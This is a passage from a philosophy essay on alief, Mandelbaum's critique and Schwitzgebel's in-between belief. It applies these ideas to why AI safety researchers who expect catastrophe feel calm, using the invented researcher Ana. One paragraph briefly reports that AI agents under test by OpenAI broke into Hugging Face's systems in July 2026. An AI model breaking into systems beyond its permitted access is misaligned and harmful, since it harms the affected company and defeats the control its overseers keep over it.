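5. So they hesitate without regarding it as true, in reality or in imagination, that the bottle holds cyanide.
6. So neither believing nor imagining that it holds cyanide explains the hesitation.

The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt, because to understand the words "not cyanide", a person may first have to imagine cyanide and then cancel the thought. Gendler replies, largely through rhetorical questions, that it would be odd for an imagined poison to go on controlling the person's hand after she has cancelled it. A better reply is that if the bare thought of cyanide causes the hesitation even after the person has rejected it, then most of what Gendler wants is already granted, since an idea can affect behaviour whether or not the person regards it as true. This doesn't show that the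 idea, the feeling and the movement form a single mental state, and her critics concentrate on that weakness.

Gendler says less about desire. The draft states the contrast most clearly: an alief triggers a response directly, whereas a belief or an act of imagination moves a person only together with a desire, real or pretended. Believing that a glass holds juice makes people drink it only if they want juice. Explaining the Skywalk walker's reaction as a desire to get off would need a reason for that desire, and the natural reason is a belief that she is in danger, which she doesn't have. Gendler suggests the name "cesire" for something that would be to desire what alief is to belief, but does not commit herself to what it would be.

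| | Involves regarding something as true | Changes when the person learns otherwise | Can be adopted at will | Leads to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Yes | Yes | No | Together with a desire |
| Imagination | Yes, within the imagined scene | No, and it need not | Mostly | Together with a real or pretended desire |
| Alief | No | Often not, though something is then amiss | No | Directly |

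Since aliefs depend on associations, two descriptions of the same thing can set off different ones. Gendler says that "not poison" and "safe to consume" may affect a person quite differently even while she is thinking that they mean the same thing. Someone with a phobia of the number 13 may be untroubled by seven plus six. A more important example is the writer's line in the *Slow Guide* about a daughter who may not reach adolescence. "Human extinction within a few years" describes the same expected event without mentioning a particular child.

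### The Skywalk in reverse

Gendler designed her account for people like the Skywalk walker, who believes that she is safe but reacts as if she were in danger. The account may not carry over to Ana, because she reacts as if she were safe despite believing that there is serious danger.

Gendler's process of elimination gives different results for Ana. Ana is sincere, so she isn't deceiving others. She defends her 40% to anyone who asks, so she doesn't look self-deceived in Gendler's sense. She hasn't forgotten it either, since her pulse stays level even as she says the word "extinction". Unlike the walker, though, she is uncertain. That could explain the pension without alief, but it can't explain the level pulse so easily, since patients with an uncertain prognosis are usually shaken. The main thing left to explain is a feeling she lacks, whereas Gendler's cases involve a feeling or movement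 that shouldn't be there.

One explanation is that Ana has an active alief that life will go on as normal, which Gendler's definition allows. It would combine a representation of her familiar desk, kettle and street with a mild feeling of ease and a behavioural readiness to carry on with the day. If the ease seems too faint to count as a feeling, Gendler also allows aliefs without an obvious one. The cues for Ana's alief would be her surroundings and habits such as the monthly pension payment, which goes out automatically. Gendler says in a footnote that stepping onto a wooden deck sets off many aliefs. Nobody notices them because they agree with what the person believes.

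Carlsmith's testimony gives this some support. He wrote that his colleagues still expected normality at a gut level, which sounds like a positive expectation. He also noticed that an AI milestone people once thought would be frightening can feel ordinary when it arrives, because the person hearing about it is in the same old apartment, in the same old socks, with the same bad back.

But this alief would not contradict what Ana believes. Her desk and kettle are signs that today is normal, and she is nearly certain that it is. Her 40% concerns the whole period up to 2050, and it's hard to see how an alief could be about that. The participants in Rozin's experiment reacted to the word "cyanide" in much the same way with "not" in front of it. If adding "not" can leave people's associations unchanged, adding "with a probability of 0.4" or "before 2050" is unlikely to change them. Ana's calm in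 the kitchen is therefore more like the ease of someone on a wooden porch, which fits their belief that they are safe, than the shudder of someone on the glass, which contradicts it.

The other explanation is that Ana has no alief of danger in most situations. This fits Gendler's account of where aliefs come from. Neither Ana nor her ancestors ever met a hostile machine, so neither inheritance nor habit has linked AI with alarm. Years of meetings may have given the word "extinction" new associations for her, such as slides, funding and a familiar argument. Gendler accepts that repeated exposure can change an alief, as it might for a guard who crosses the Skywalk every day. Carlsmith's testimony also supports this explanation. When he tried to remember what talk of human-level AI used to call up in him, he concluded that it was probably "just a blank".

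Ana does not entirely lack such an alief, though. When the new model did her task, she saw something, felt a jolt and pushed back her chair, which matches the three parts of the definition. She may have had this alief for years without meeting its cue, or she may have acquired it that evening, in which case Gendler's rule means that she didn't have it before. Her behaviour doesn't show which is true. The jolt might not have been fear, since people also start when they are surprised or delighted.

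The two explanations differ on whether Ana would struggle to act on her belief. Suppose she became confident that paying into her pension was a mistake, but still could not bring herself to press the button that would stop the payments. Her hesitation would then resemble the walker's, and an alief of normal life would explain it well. If she pressed the button without a qualm, there would be no sign of anything pulling against her belief. Nothing in her story suggests that she had to force herself to change careers. In her case, it is simpler to say that the alarm is missing, because calm needs no special state to explain it when nothing alarming is in view.

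Other researchers may differ from Ana. Albahari (2014) suggests that even on a glass platform, a person with a phobia of heights may need a different description from one who merely hesitates. Hinton avoids thinking about his family's future because it could be awful. He seems to have the alief that Ana usually lacks, and to avoid what triggers it.

### When alarm should come

If aliefs underlie alarm, researchers should become frightened when they meet the right cue, and a new argument or a higher estimate should frighten them much less. Gendler finds the same idea in David Hume. Hume tells how Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the other Greeks' fleet, which would have left Athens supreme at sea. Only Aristides heard the details. He told the Athenians that nothing could be more advantageous than the plan and nothing more unjust, and they voted it down. Hume thought the advantage tempted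 them less because they knew it only in general terms. The danger in a p(doom) is also described only in general terms.

Carlsmith's reactions match the prediction fairly well. He had expected language models to improve fast, and he says he had no good reason to be surprised by the ones that appeared around early 2023. He still had a gut reaction when he first played with one, and "fire alarm" is one of the phrases he uses to describe it. Earlier, a somewhat clever AI had startled him by answering aloud in a human-sounding voice, although he had used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and could easily have imagined a better one.

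In April 2023 he opened the "Generative Agents" paper, in which researchers put 25 artificial characters into a small world like that of the video game *The Sims*. The characters organised a Valentine's Day party, among other things. When he looked at the picture in the paper, he felt his gut move towards the idea that he lives in a computer simulation. A friend had told him months before that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he had agreed without feeling much. The paper added almost nothing to what he already expected, so his reaction is an unusually clear example of a gut feeling changing when beliefs barely do, although the feeling concerned simulations and not catastrophe.

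In his nightmare, Carlsmith was at the launch of a new AI system, which immediately wrote each person there a message that no known intelligence could have composed. He read his, felt a cold electric bolt and thought, "it's just like they said", while the room fell into chaos. Awake, he would have said without hesitation that superintelligence would be terrifying, but in the dream he had to read the message before he felt it. Gendler's definition of alief covers this reaction because a cue can come from a person's own mind as well as from their surroundings.

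A speaker quoted in *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists* describes a similar experience with a war. A couple of days before it began, the speaker had come to think it might happen: "I understood with logic, but not with my heart." When it started, the shock was among the most intense emotions of the speaker's life. This is weaker support than it seems, because the outbreak turned a possibility into a fact, and anyone who updated sensibly would also have become more alarmed. Carlsmith's reactions to things he already expected are better evidence. The jolt that left Ana's estimate at 40% would be too, if she were a real person rather than an invented example.

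The summer of 2026 brought much stronger cues. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR described the break-in in a report the following month. On Gendler's account, researchers who had long predicted this kind of behaviour could have become more frightened even if their estimates hardly changed. Their public statements don't show whether they did. Hubinger's post that September mentions no feeling. Kokotajlo's statement of fear followed METR's report on the pace of AI development, and a measurement of pace is more like an argument than like a break-in. Testing the prediction would have required asking the same researchers about their fear and their estimates before July and again afterwards.

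Even then, the prediction could be hard to refute. Gendler counts thoughts among the cues, so an argument can set off an alief if it contains the right image. Anyone who got frightened while reading an argument could then be said to have met a cue. The account is testable only if the cues are specified in advance. Meeting a capable machine is a reasonable candidate for a cue, but Carlsmith reports that people sometimes react surprisingly little when they meet one, and that they get used to it quickly.

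People can also arrange cues for themselves. Gendler sets her watch five minutes fast, and seeing the later time makes her hurry even though she knows it is wrong. She concludes that a person can cultivate an alief without fooling herself, which would not work for a belief. The tattoo that the writer of the *Slow Guide* wears as a reminder could work in a similar way. *How to emotionally grasp the risks of AI safety* recommends visualising the catastrophe, because changing one's opinion doesn't guarantee that one will "get it on a gut level".

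### How AI safety forums use the word

LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI write, uses Gendler's term more loosely than she does. It defines alief as a "belief-like attitude, behavior, or expectation that can coexist with a contradictory belief". It also treats the word as a pun on the theory that people have a fast, automatic way of thinking (System 1) and a slow, deliberate one (System 2). "A-liefs" belong to System 1 and "B-liefs" to System 2.

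On this usage, someone can alieve that something is the case, and any gut-level expectation counts as an alief. One could naturally say that Ana believes there is a 40% chance of extinction but alieves that she will collect her pension. Carlsmith contrasts his head with his gut, and "alieve" could easily replace the words he uses about his gut.

Gendler sometimes writes loosely that the Skywalk's visitors "alieve that it is dangerous", and admits to wavering over whether a simpler form of the word would have been better. Strictly, though, a person alieves a cluster, such as the drop, the fear and the urge to retreat, rather than alieving that something is the case. This matters for Ana because "I will collect my pension" is true or false, has a date attached, and could serve as a premise when she decides whether to buy a smaller flat. If she has a gut-level expectation with that content,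 it can conflict with her stated probability in a way that the sight of a kettle can't, and it is much closer to being a second belief.

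## Objections to alief: Mandelbaum's dilemma and simpler explanations

Gendler does not settle whether an alief can contain a claim. She writes that it may represent things "perhaps propositionally, perhaps non-propositionally". Eric Mandelbaum, a philosopher at the City University of New York, argues in *Against Alief* (2013) that this creates a dilemma, because her theory has a problem whichever answer she gives.

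1. An alief's content is either propositional or merely associative.
2. If it is propositional, nothing separates aliefs from beliefs and other states that psychologists already recognise.
3. If it is merely associative, aliefs cannot explain the behaviour that Gendler introduced them to explain.
4. Either way, there is little reason to add aliefs to the list of mental states.

Mandelbaum aims the dilemma at what he calls "robust" alief, a kind of mental state that nobody had noticed before. On a "deflated" reading, "alief" is only a new name for states that everyone already accepts. He doesn't object to the name, but he points out that it would not give Gendler what she wanted. She introduced aliefs to avoid saying that the participants in Rozin's experiment irrationally believe a bottle of sugar is cyanide, but if "alief" is a name for certain odd beliefs, they do believe that.

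### If aliefs contain claims

Mandelbaum argues that ordinary beliefs have every feature in Gendler's definition of alief. An alief links a representation to a feeling and a readiness to move, but so does the belief that there is a tiger in one's bed. Even the concept of a penguin on its own makes people quicker to recognise the word "penguin", and he suggests that it gives them a faintly warm feeling. He cites research from Mike Tarr's laboratory proposing that all concepts carry a "microvalence", a trace of liking or disliking usually too slight to notice. Such traces would explain how someone with a cupboard full of mugs can pick one without comparing them. Mandelbaum admits that there was still little evidence for them.

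The other features Gendler lists don't distinguish alief from belief either. People can hold beliefs without being aware of them, and they go on believing things while thinking about something else. Cues from inside or outside the body can activate a belief, as when a rumbling stomach makes someone realise that she is hungry.

This comparison omits two features of alief that Jennifer Nagel treats as essential in *Gendler on alief* (2011). Nagel notes that, on Gendler's account, a person can alieve something without accepting it as true, and an alief can lead to action without a desire. The belief about the tiger differs on both counts. Someone who discovers that the tiger is a cushion stops believing there is a tiger, and the belief makes her run only because she wants to live. So Mandelbaum has shown that aliefs and beliefs can have the same parts. To show that they are the same kind of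 state, he would also have to show that aliefs don't have these two features.

### What "avoid" applies to

If an alief instead contains only associations, Mandelbaum argues, it does not specify what to avoid. Gendler gives the content of the alief in the poison experiment as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid". Those three ideas give the participant no more reason to avoid the bottle than to avoid the window, yet she is wary only of the bottle with the cyanide label and of what came out of it. Mandelbaum uses the term "binding" for attaching the danger to that bottle, and he thinks that only a structured thought can do it, such as "that is dangerous cyanide, avoid it".

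Mandelbaum argues that associations normally spread more widely. In one experiment, people who held a warm cup of coffee were friendlier towards people in general, but not towards the cup. (Other laboratories have since failed to reproduce this result, though the argument doesn't depend on it.) Adding a mental picture of the bottle wouldn't help, because the picture would only be a fourth item in the row. As Mandelbaum puts it, a person who thinks "sexy wildebeest" has odd tastes, whereas a person who thinks "sexy" and then "wildebeest" is just lost in a stream of consciousness.

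The binding argument is weaker than it looks, because the alief doesn't have to supply the target by itself. Albahari holds that aliefs only modify actions that beliefs and desires have already started. On her view, the participant is reaching for a particular glass, guided by ordinary beliefs about where it is and what the experimenter has asked her to do. An alief could slow her hand without representing the glass, just as a stiff elbow would. It slows her only at that glass because only that glass reminds her of the label. This reply works for hesitation, which most of Gendler's cases involve, but not for a participant who pushes the glass away, since that action has a target of its own.

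### What other people would drink

Mandelbaum's other argument concerns inference. If someone who had just taken part in the experiment had to guess whether other people would drink from the bottle labelled cyanide, she would probably guess that they would rather not. Mandelbaum suggests that she reasons, perhaps unconsciously, that the bottle contains poison, that people don't like drinking poison, and that they will therefore avoid it. Associations cannot serve as premises, so the state that supplies the premise "the bottle contains poison" must be propositional.

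One reply is that her ordinary beliefs could supply the premises. Mandelbaum answers that those beliefs would lead her to predict no preference, because she believes both bottles hold sugar and assumes that the other participants are sensible and know it too. But this answer works only if she thinks people are always sensible about labels, and anyone who has watched a friend shudder at a harmless spider knows that people aren't always sensible. She can predict that a skull and crossbones will put people off without believing, at any level, that the bottle contains poison.

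She might also imagine herself in their place and notice her own reluctance. Mandelbaum objects that aliefs would then have to respond to imagined scenes, which he considers a serious amendment to the theory. It doesn't seem to be one, because Gendler's definition already includes cues from inside a person's own mind. Mandelbaum also expects participants to make this prediction, but he doesn't report anyone testing whether they do.

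Mandelbaum has better evidence in a study of celebrity clothing by Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom. People will pay more for clothes worn by a celebrity they like, but the premium shrinks if someone has washed them since. His example is a bandana worn by George Clooney. People have no bad associations with clean laundry that could cancel their good associations with Clooney. He concludes that they unconsciously think the bandana contains some Clooney essence, combine this with what they know about washing, and infer that the essence has gone.

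A fan's lower offer for a washed bandana could come from ordinary, conscious beliefs. A worn bandana really carries traces of its wearer and washing removes them, so a fan who wants those traces has reason to offer less. Rozin's students were also reluctant to wear a murderer's sweater that had been freshly laundered. If knowledge about washing combines with these attitudes as freely as it combines with beliefs, it should have reduced their reluctance more. Mandelbaum could reply that people think evil is harder to wash out than charm, but then the feeling is driving the inferences.

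### Implicit attitudes as beliefs

Mandelbaum suspects that ordinary beliefs explain Gendler's cases, although these beliefs are unconscious and people did not reason their way to them. He defends a similar view of prejudice in *Attitude, Inference, Association* (Mandelbaum, 2014). Psychologists have found that people who sincerely endorse racial equality may still smile less at Black people or end conversations with them sooner. Most researchers explain these implicit biases by associations, such as one between a group and an unpleasant feeling, and Gendler counts the biases as aliefs. Mandelbaum thinks the biases are beliefs, such as the belief that Black men are dangerous.

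Mandelbaum's test depends on how attitudes change. An association can weaken in two ways: one of its parts can keep turning up without the other, as when a pigeon pecks a bar and food stops coming, or one part can become linked to an opposite feeling. Argument has no direct effect. Mandelbaum writes that if he associates ten o'clock with beer, good advice won't stop him thinking of beer at ten, though he may now feel bad about it. So if reasons or information can directly change an implicit attitude, it doesn't have an associative structure. How an attitude was learned doesn't settle its structure, because a single bad meal can create an association and conditioning can produce a belief.

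In *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, the philosopher Neil Levy describes the kind of experiment that Mandelbaum relies on. Experimenters told participants that a group they implicitly disliked also disliked a new group. The participants' implicit attitudes to the new group became positive, seemingly because they concluded that their enemy's enemy was a friend. Association alone should have made the new group less popular, because it was now connected with the disliked one.

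This is the hardest result for a purely associative account to explain. A commenter on Levy's post pointed to a "unified theory" by the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues, which uses associations to explain such patterns of consistency. Levy doubted that it could explain a dislike turning into a liking. The commenter accepted this doubt but thought it was an open question whether the reasoning took place in the implicit attitudes themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicit Bias*, Alex Madva argues that associative states can form and change rapidly, so speed alone doesn't show that an attitude has changed through reasoning.

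Mandelbaum also treats several laboratory tests of implicit attitudes as interchangeable, although he notes that they correlate poorly. He assumes that one mental structure underlies most implicit biases, an assumption he calls "probably false, strictly speaking". An experiment that changes people's scores on one test may therefore reveal little about the others. In an experiment Nagel describes, Olson and Fazio paired Black faces with pleasant words and images, hidden in a stream of other material. Participants did not notice the pairings, but a bias typical of white Americans disappeared from their scores on an implicit measure and was still absent two days later. Their answers to questionnaires about race did not change. An associative account predicts this result, but it doesn't refute Mandelbaum, since beliefs too might change through conditioning. *What we can and can't infer about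 implicit bias from debiasing experiments* (Byrd, 2019) argues that even if non-associative methods change implicit bias, both the received view and its recent challenger are false.

Levy accepts that implicit attitudes are not mere associations, but he doesn't think they are beliefs either. He calls them "patchy endorsements". They have content that can be true or false, but they support only some of the inferences that a belief would, and sometimes inferences that no belief should. His main example is the label "not poison", which bothered Rozin's participants because the process behind their reaction ignored the word "not", whereas believing that a bottle is not poisonous would lead nobody to conclude that it might be.

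Levy's proposal damages the dilemma more than any defence of pure association does, because he rejects the second premise. On his view, a state can have propositional content and still not work as a belief does. Nanay (2021), in *Implicit Bias as Mental Imagery*, rejects both options and attributes implicit bias to mental imagery, which he regards as neither a propositional attitude nor a mere association. Imagery is already a familiar kind of state, so his account gives no support to robust alief. Levy's might, since a patchy endorsement is a new kind of state and explains much of what Gendler used alief to explain.

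### Explaining the cases without alief

Some critics think familiar states can explain Gendler's cases without any unconscious belief in poison. Nagel suggests that strong desires may be enough. The desire to stay alive may be so strong and inflexible that the mere appearance of a drop triggers it, and the weaker desire for an enjoyable walk cannot outweigh it. Because the desire to stay alive hardly ever varies, it would then look as though no desire was involved.

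She adds a problem about animals, which on her reading of Gendler have aliefs but no beliefs. A hungry animal goes after hidden food and a full one doesn't. If alief moves an animal without the help of desire, Gendler has to say either that hunger produces a different alief, which multiplies aliefs, or that aliefs interact with desires after all, which removes one of the features that set them apart from beliefs.

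In *Aliefs Don't Exist, Though Some of Their Relatives Do* (2012), a reply to Gendler, Gregory Currie and Anna Ichino argue that imagination explains some of the cases. They think the cases are too varied for one new state to explain. Ichino (2014) argues that many superstitions, such as avoiding ladders, are not really beliefs, so she would not treat these reactions as hidden beliefs, as Mandelbaum does. Her view fits the Skywalk well, since a visitor can easily picture the fall. It fits the bottle labelled "not sodium cyanide" less well, unless reading the label is enough to make people imagine that the bottle contains cyanide.

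Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a new state. He distinguishes the judgments people avow from the beliefs they hold explicitly, the beliefs they hold implicitly and could state if prompted, and the beliefs they would reach by an easy inference. He says that a sincere judgment that conflicts with an implicit belief is not mysterious enough to call for a new category. It is fair to ask for that proof, but a person could bring an implicit belief, in his sense, to mind and report it, and the Skywalk visitor who searches her mind for a belief that the glass is unsafe doesn't find one.

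### What would make alief a kind of its own

Muller and Bashour (2011), in *Why Alief is Not a Legitimate Psychological Category*, object to how Gendler distinguishes alief from belief. She ties belief to a norm of rationality and groups together states that fail to meet it. They argue that failing the same standard doesn't make those states a single kind, and that her category mixes habits with instincts. The second objection seems weaker, because states with different origins can still belong to the same kind. A fear of heights and a habit of reaching for one's wallet have different origins, but so do a belief based on seeing rain and a belief based on hearing a forecast.

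Michael Brownstein and Madva answer the other complaint by changing the theory. In *The Normativity of Automaticity* (2012), they keep alief but argue that Gendler overlooks how sensitive it is to norms. A gallery visitor steps back from a large painting until the distance feels right, without working anything out, and can get it wrong. If aliefs can be better or worse in this way, they are not just states that fail to be rational. This means giving up Gendler's contrast between beliefs, which respond to reality, and aliefs, which don't. Nagel also doubts that contrast, citing a version of the card game with good and bad decks in which players seemed to favour the good decks before they could explain why. Other researchers dispute how little the players knew at that stage, but agree that people can choose well without conscious judgment.

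Nagel also gives evidence that explicit judgments can be less reliable than implicit attitudes. Experimenters had people spend an hour on tedious tasks, then paid them $1 or $20 to tell someone else that the tasks had been fun. Those who received $1 later rated the tasks more highly than those who received $20, presumably because $1 was too little to justify the lie. In a later experiment of this kind, people's explicit attitudes moved towards what they had said, but their implicit attitudes did not change. Nagel suggests that small social rewards for voicing an opinion might have the same effect outside the laboratory. If so, when a researcher predicts catastrophe but feels calm, her prediction may be out of line with the evidence, rather than her calm.

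Mandelbaum suggests that a robust notion of alief might survive if an alief as a whole explained something that its parts do not. The fear explains why the Skywalk visitor feels afraid and the urge to retreat explains why she draws back, so he thinks that joining them into one state adds nothing. Nagel is more sympathetic, because nature may supply such reactions in bundles. But she points out that the parts seem to act in sequence, with the sight of the drop causing the anxiety and the anxiety causing the hesitation, which supports an explanation by parts.

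Mandelbaum thinks the most promising difference between aliefs and beliefs is in how they respond to evidence. An alief would be a distinct kind of state if it had propositional content but changed only through habit, while the person's beliefs changed with the evidence. Such a case is hard to find because beliefs can be stubborn too, and he cites doomsday cults whose members became more confident after the predicted day had passed. The bottle experiment may be an example of a distinct alief, since the participant's belief that the bottle contains sugar follows the evidence and her reaction doesn't. But Mandelbaum can always call the reaction a stubborn belief, and then the dispute is largely about what counts as a belief.

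Albahari offers a different functional role. She argues that beliefs evolved to track how things are, and that they guide action together with desires. Even a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, so she credits it with a false belief. Aliefs serve to speed up reactions. They ready the body and affect how a person acts, but they don't guide the action. To tell the two apart, she asks how someone would typically act and feel if they believed the opposite of what they say they believe. A visitor who believed the Skywalk was unsafe would be terrified and get off, so one who walks out with sweaty palms and a grin has only an alief. A phobic visitor does behave as if her life were in danger, so Albahari says the visitor believes both that the platform is safe and that it isn't.

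This gives alief a distinct role, but alief explains less than Gendler hoped. Nagel reports a finding that raises a doubt about how Albahari distinguishes the walker from the phobic visitor. People with and without a phobia of spiders did not differ significantly on two tests of automatic associations with spiders. The researchers concluded that only people without the phobia override the automatic reaction. If heights work in the same way, the walker and the phobic visitor may share one automatic reaction and differ in self-control, in which case we needn't attribute a second belief to the phobic visitor.

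### Ana's pension

If Ana plans her old age on the premise that she will collect her pension, then on Mandelbaum's argument she believes that premise, and this belief is in tension with her stated 40%. A researcher who says she "alieves" that she will grow old, using the word loosely as people do on AI safety forums, may be describing such a belief.

Paying into a pension doesn't show that Ana has this belief, since saving may make sense on her estimate too. Other choices could show whether she has it. Suppose a company offers her £70 now for £100 that she can draw only after 2050, both in today's prices. If there is at most a 60% chance that anyone will be alive to draw the £100, it is worth no more than £60 to her on average. The £70 is then the better deal unless she expects to need the money much more in old age or can earn a good return by leaving it invested. If she refuses because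 "I'll want it when I'm seventy", she has treated her survival as settled. An association between pensions and comfort could make the offer feel unwelcome, but it could not explain why she gives that reason.

Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argue that if a state differs enough from belief, the action it explains no longer looks intentional. That may not matter much for a shudder on a glass floor, which is rarely intentional anyway. But refusing the £70 is a deliberate act done for a reason, so Glüer and Wikforss would have grounds for saying that an alief cannot explain it. This gives philosophers who doubt that alief explains deliberate action another reason to look for a belief.

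Ana might instead have no expectation of normality beyond her estimate, and be calm only because nothing around her triggers a sense of danger. Then alief has almost nothing to explain. She doesn't associate AI with alarm, and every party to this dispute accepts that people have associations. The binding problem suggests why this association is hard to form. Rozin's participants could be wary of a bottle on a table, but Ana has nothing in front of her to be wary of, so "extinction, dread, flee" would not direct her away from anything.

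Albahari's question doesn't settle which description is right. If Ana believed that extinction was very unlikely, she would presumably sleep well, keep a level pulse and pay into her pension, as she does. But a person who put the risk at 40% and had already changed her career because of it might live the same way, since she couldn't escape the danger by stepping off a platform. The question works for the Skywalk because believing in danger and believing in safety lead to different behaviour on the spot.

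The strongest case for alief is Ana's jolt on the evening the new model did her task. Mandelbaum would say that fright or surprise explains what she felt and a startle response explains why she pushed her chair back, and nothing in her story shows that the feeling and the movement were parts of a single state.

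## In-between belief: Schwitzgebel's dispositional account

Gendler and Mandelbaum disagree about which mental state makes the Skywalk visitor shudder, but both treat her belief about the glass as separate from her reactions to it. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks that people's reactions are part of believing. In his view, to believe something is to tend to act, think and feel in certain ways, and a person can have some of these tendencies without the rest. If he is right, Ana's calm may mean that she is somewhere between having a 40% credence in extinction and not having it.

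### From thin ice to beer in the fridge

Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, starts from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's 1949 passage on what it is to believe that the ice is dangerously thin. The believer says so without hesitation, agrees when others say it, objects when they deny it, and draws conclusions from it. The believer also tends to skate carefully, shudder, imagine possible accidents and warn others on the ice. Ryle counted the wariness and the shudder as parts of the belief, along with the statements.

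Carlsmith, as he describes his early years in the field, had about half of the dispositions on Ryle's list. He argued that AI was dangerous, drew conclusions from this, and chose work that amounted to warning others. But he did not shudder, and when he tried to dwell on the disaster, only "nano-bots" came to mind.

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, turns Ryle's list into a general account, using the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Ordinary people associate many dispositions with this belief, and he calls the whole cluster its "dispositional stereotype". (The word has nothing to do with prejudice here. Stripes and four legs are part of the stereotype of a tiger in the same sense.) He sorts the dispositions into three kinds:

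- Behavioural dispositions are tendencies to do and say things, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer, or offering one to a thirsty guest.
- Phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have certain conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised on opening the fridge and finding no beer.
- Cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter other mental states, such as concluding that there is beer in the house.

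To believe that there is beer in the fridge is just to fit this cluster closely enough, in the respects that matter at the time. The list of dispositions is open-ended, and people disagree about which marginal ones belong on it, but they agree well enough about the central ones. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, not even the inner feeling of assent, because people can assent to sentences they don't really understand, or deceive themselves. So Ana's sincere answer of "40%" is strong evidence about what she believes, but cannot establish it alone.

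Phenomenal dispositions separate this account from behaviourism, which tried to explain the mind entirely in terms of outward behaviour. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain but train themselves not to show it. A behaviourist has trouble saying that they are in pain, whereas Schwitzgebel can say that they feel pain and have a clear reason for hiding it. Because his account includes experience as well as behaviour, a researcher's lack of dread can matter even if she behaves exactly as a frightened person would.

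*A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel 2012) extends the account to hopes, loves and values, and gives it a motto: "To have an attitude is, at root, to live a certain way." Schwitzgebel compares believing to having a personality trait. An extravert enjoys parties, talks a lot and takes the lead in company, and nobody supposes that a person with all of these tendencies might still not be an extravert underneath. He calls his account "superficial" in this sense. Defining cats by their fur, their legs and their habit of chasing mice is likewise superficial, while defining them by their DNA is deep.

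### Excuses and their limits

A person can have a belief and still fail to show a disposition that goes with it. Joe may know that there is beer in his fridge but not offer any because he is stingy. Ryle's skater may not warn the others because the sun has blinded him, or because he would enjoy watching them fall through. Schwitzgebel says that such people have an excuse, because dispositions, like most generalisations in science, hold only if other things are equal. A river wears away the outer bank at a bend, for example, but not if it is frozen.

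Excuses need limits, because with enough of them one could credit anybody with any belief. A man who never wears a coat or takes an umbrella and is surprised by every shower could be said to believe that it always rains, if we accepted a new excuse each time. Schwitzgebel suggests, as a rough guide, rejecting an excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation useless. He doesn't think anyone can write down an exact rule.

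In practice, it matters how far the failure spreads. If Joe stays silent because speaking would set off a bomb, he still thinks to himself that there is beer in the fridge, and he will offer some once the bomb is gone. If he denies having any beer, and is neither lying nor confused about the question, he will probably depart from the pattern in many other ways, and the natural conclusion is that he doesn't realise the beer is there. It also matters how much the failure bears on whatever people want to know about him.

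The Skywalk visitor passes both tests. In a footnote, Schwitzgebel agrees with Gendler that someone trembling on a high glass floor still believes it will hold. The visitor departs from the pattern only narrowly and arguably has an excuse, and her inferences and other judgments are still those of someone who thinks the floor is solid.

### Juliet, Kaipeng and Ben

Schwitzgebel is more interested in people whose departures are broad. He describes three of them.

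Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has critically studied the research on race and intelligence. She is convinced that all races are equally intelligent, and she argues for this sincerely and often. Yet on the first day of term the black students never look bright to her, and she is more surprised when one of them makes an insightful comment than when a white or Asian student does. This affects her grading, and on hiring committees a black applicant needs more evidence to convince her. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it.

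Kaipeng has accepted the Stoics' arguments that death is not bad, and he finds them compelling each time he repeats them. But he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain. He also regrets the deaths of good people for those people's sake, and takes steps to avoid his own death.

Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. On each of the next two days, he drives towards the bridge anyway. He doesn't allow extra time for the journey, and he asks his spouse to collect the dry cleaning without noticing that his new route goes past the cleaner's.

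Kaipeng's case is the closest to the reverse of Ana's. He trembles at death even though he judges it harmless, while she judges that something terrible is fairly likely and does not tremble. But Kaipeng's trouble goes well beyond trembling, because in most of what he does and feels he is indistinguishable from a man who thinks that death is bad.

Schwitzgebel argues that people like these show "believes" to be a vague word. His reasoning runs roughly as follows.

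1. Believing something consists in having a broad cluster of dispositions.
2. Excuses have limits, so some people lack part of a cluster without an excuse.
3. There is therefore a range of cases between having the whole cluster and having none of it.
4. No sharp line divides this range into believers and non-believers.
5. So "believes" is a vague predicate, and in the middle of the range it is not quite right either to say that a person believes or to say that they don't.

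Like "believes", many ordinary words have in-between cases. A man of five foot eleven is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Schwitzgebel's computer is stable except when he has just run a print job. If his son wants to play games on it during a flight, he should say it is stable, but if a friend wants to print her dissertation, he should say it isn't. A careful description would include when it crashes. Likewise, someone who wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate should hear that she believes in racial equality, but a black student deciding whether to take her class should hear that she doesn't, even though her state of mind is the same in both cases.

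Schwitzgebel thinks that even if we knew everything about how Juliet acts, thinks and feels, there would be no correct yes-or-no answer to whether she has the belief, rather than a real answer hidden from us. He also thinks this argument doesn't depend on his own theory, because rival theories define belief by the role a state plays in a person's mental life, and a state may play only part of that role.

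The argument shows that there can be in-between believers, but not that any particular person is one. "Tall" is vague, and a man of six foot eight is still tall. Whether Juliet is in between depends on how broad and central her departures are, and Schwitzgebel relies mainly on his detailed description of her to show that she is. He also argues against several other ways of describing her, including that she holds two contradictory beliefs. Ana needs the same detailed treatment.

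### A 40% credence is not half a belief

Ana's credence of 40% is a definite attitude to an uncertain matter. It is easy to confuse with in-between belief because both seem to lie between yes and no, but in-between belief is an indefinite attitude, and the matter may not be uncertain at all. For example, Ben's bridge is definitely closed, and he has no doubts about the email.

Two people can both say there is a 40% chance of rain tomorrow when only one of them clearly has that credence. The first packs an umbrella, books an indoor table in case, and isn't much surprised whatever the weather does. The second laughs at a friend for bringing an umbrella and is astonished when it pours.

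Schwitzgebel's example is Geraldine, whose teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. Over lunch she criticises a friend's parenting because his daughter uses drugs, and sincerely denies that Adam has any such problem. When Adam comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and sees through his denials. In some situations she is quite sure that he smokes, and in others she is quite sure that he doesn't. A steady confidence of 0.6 doesn't describe her, because someone with that confidence would hedge both at lunch and when Adam came home.

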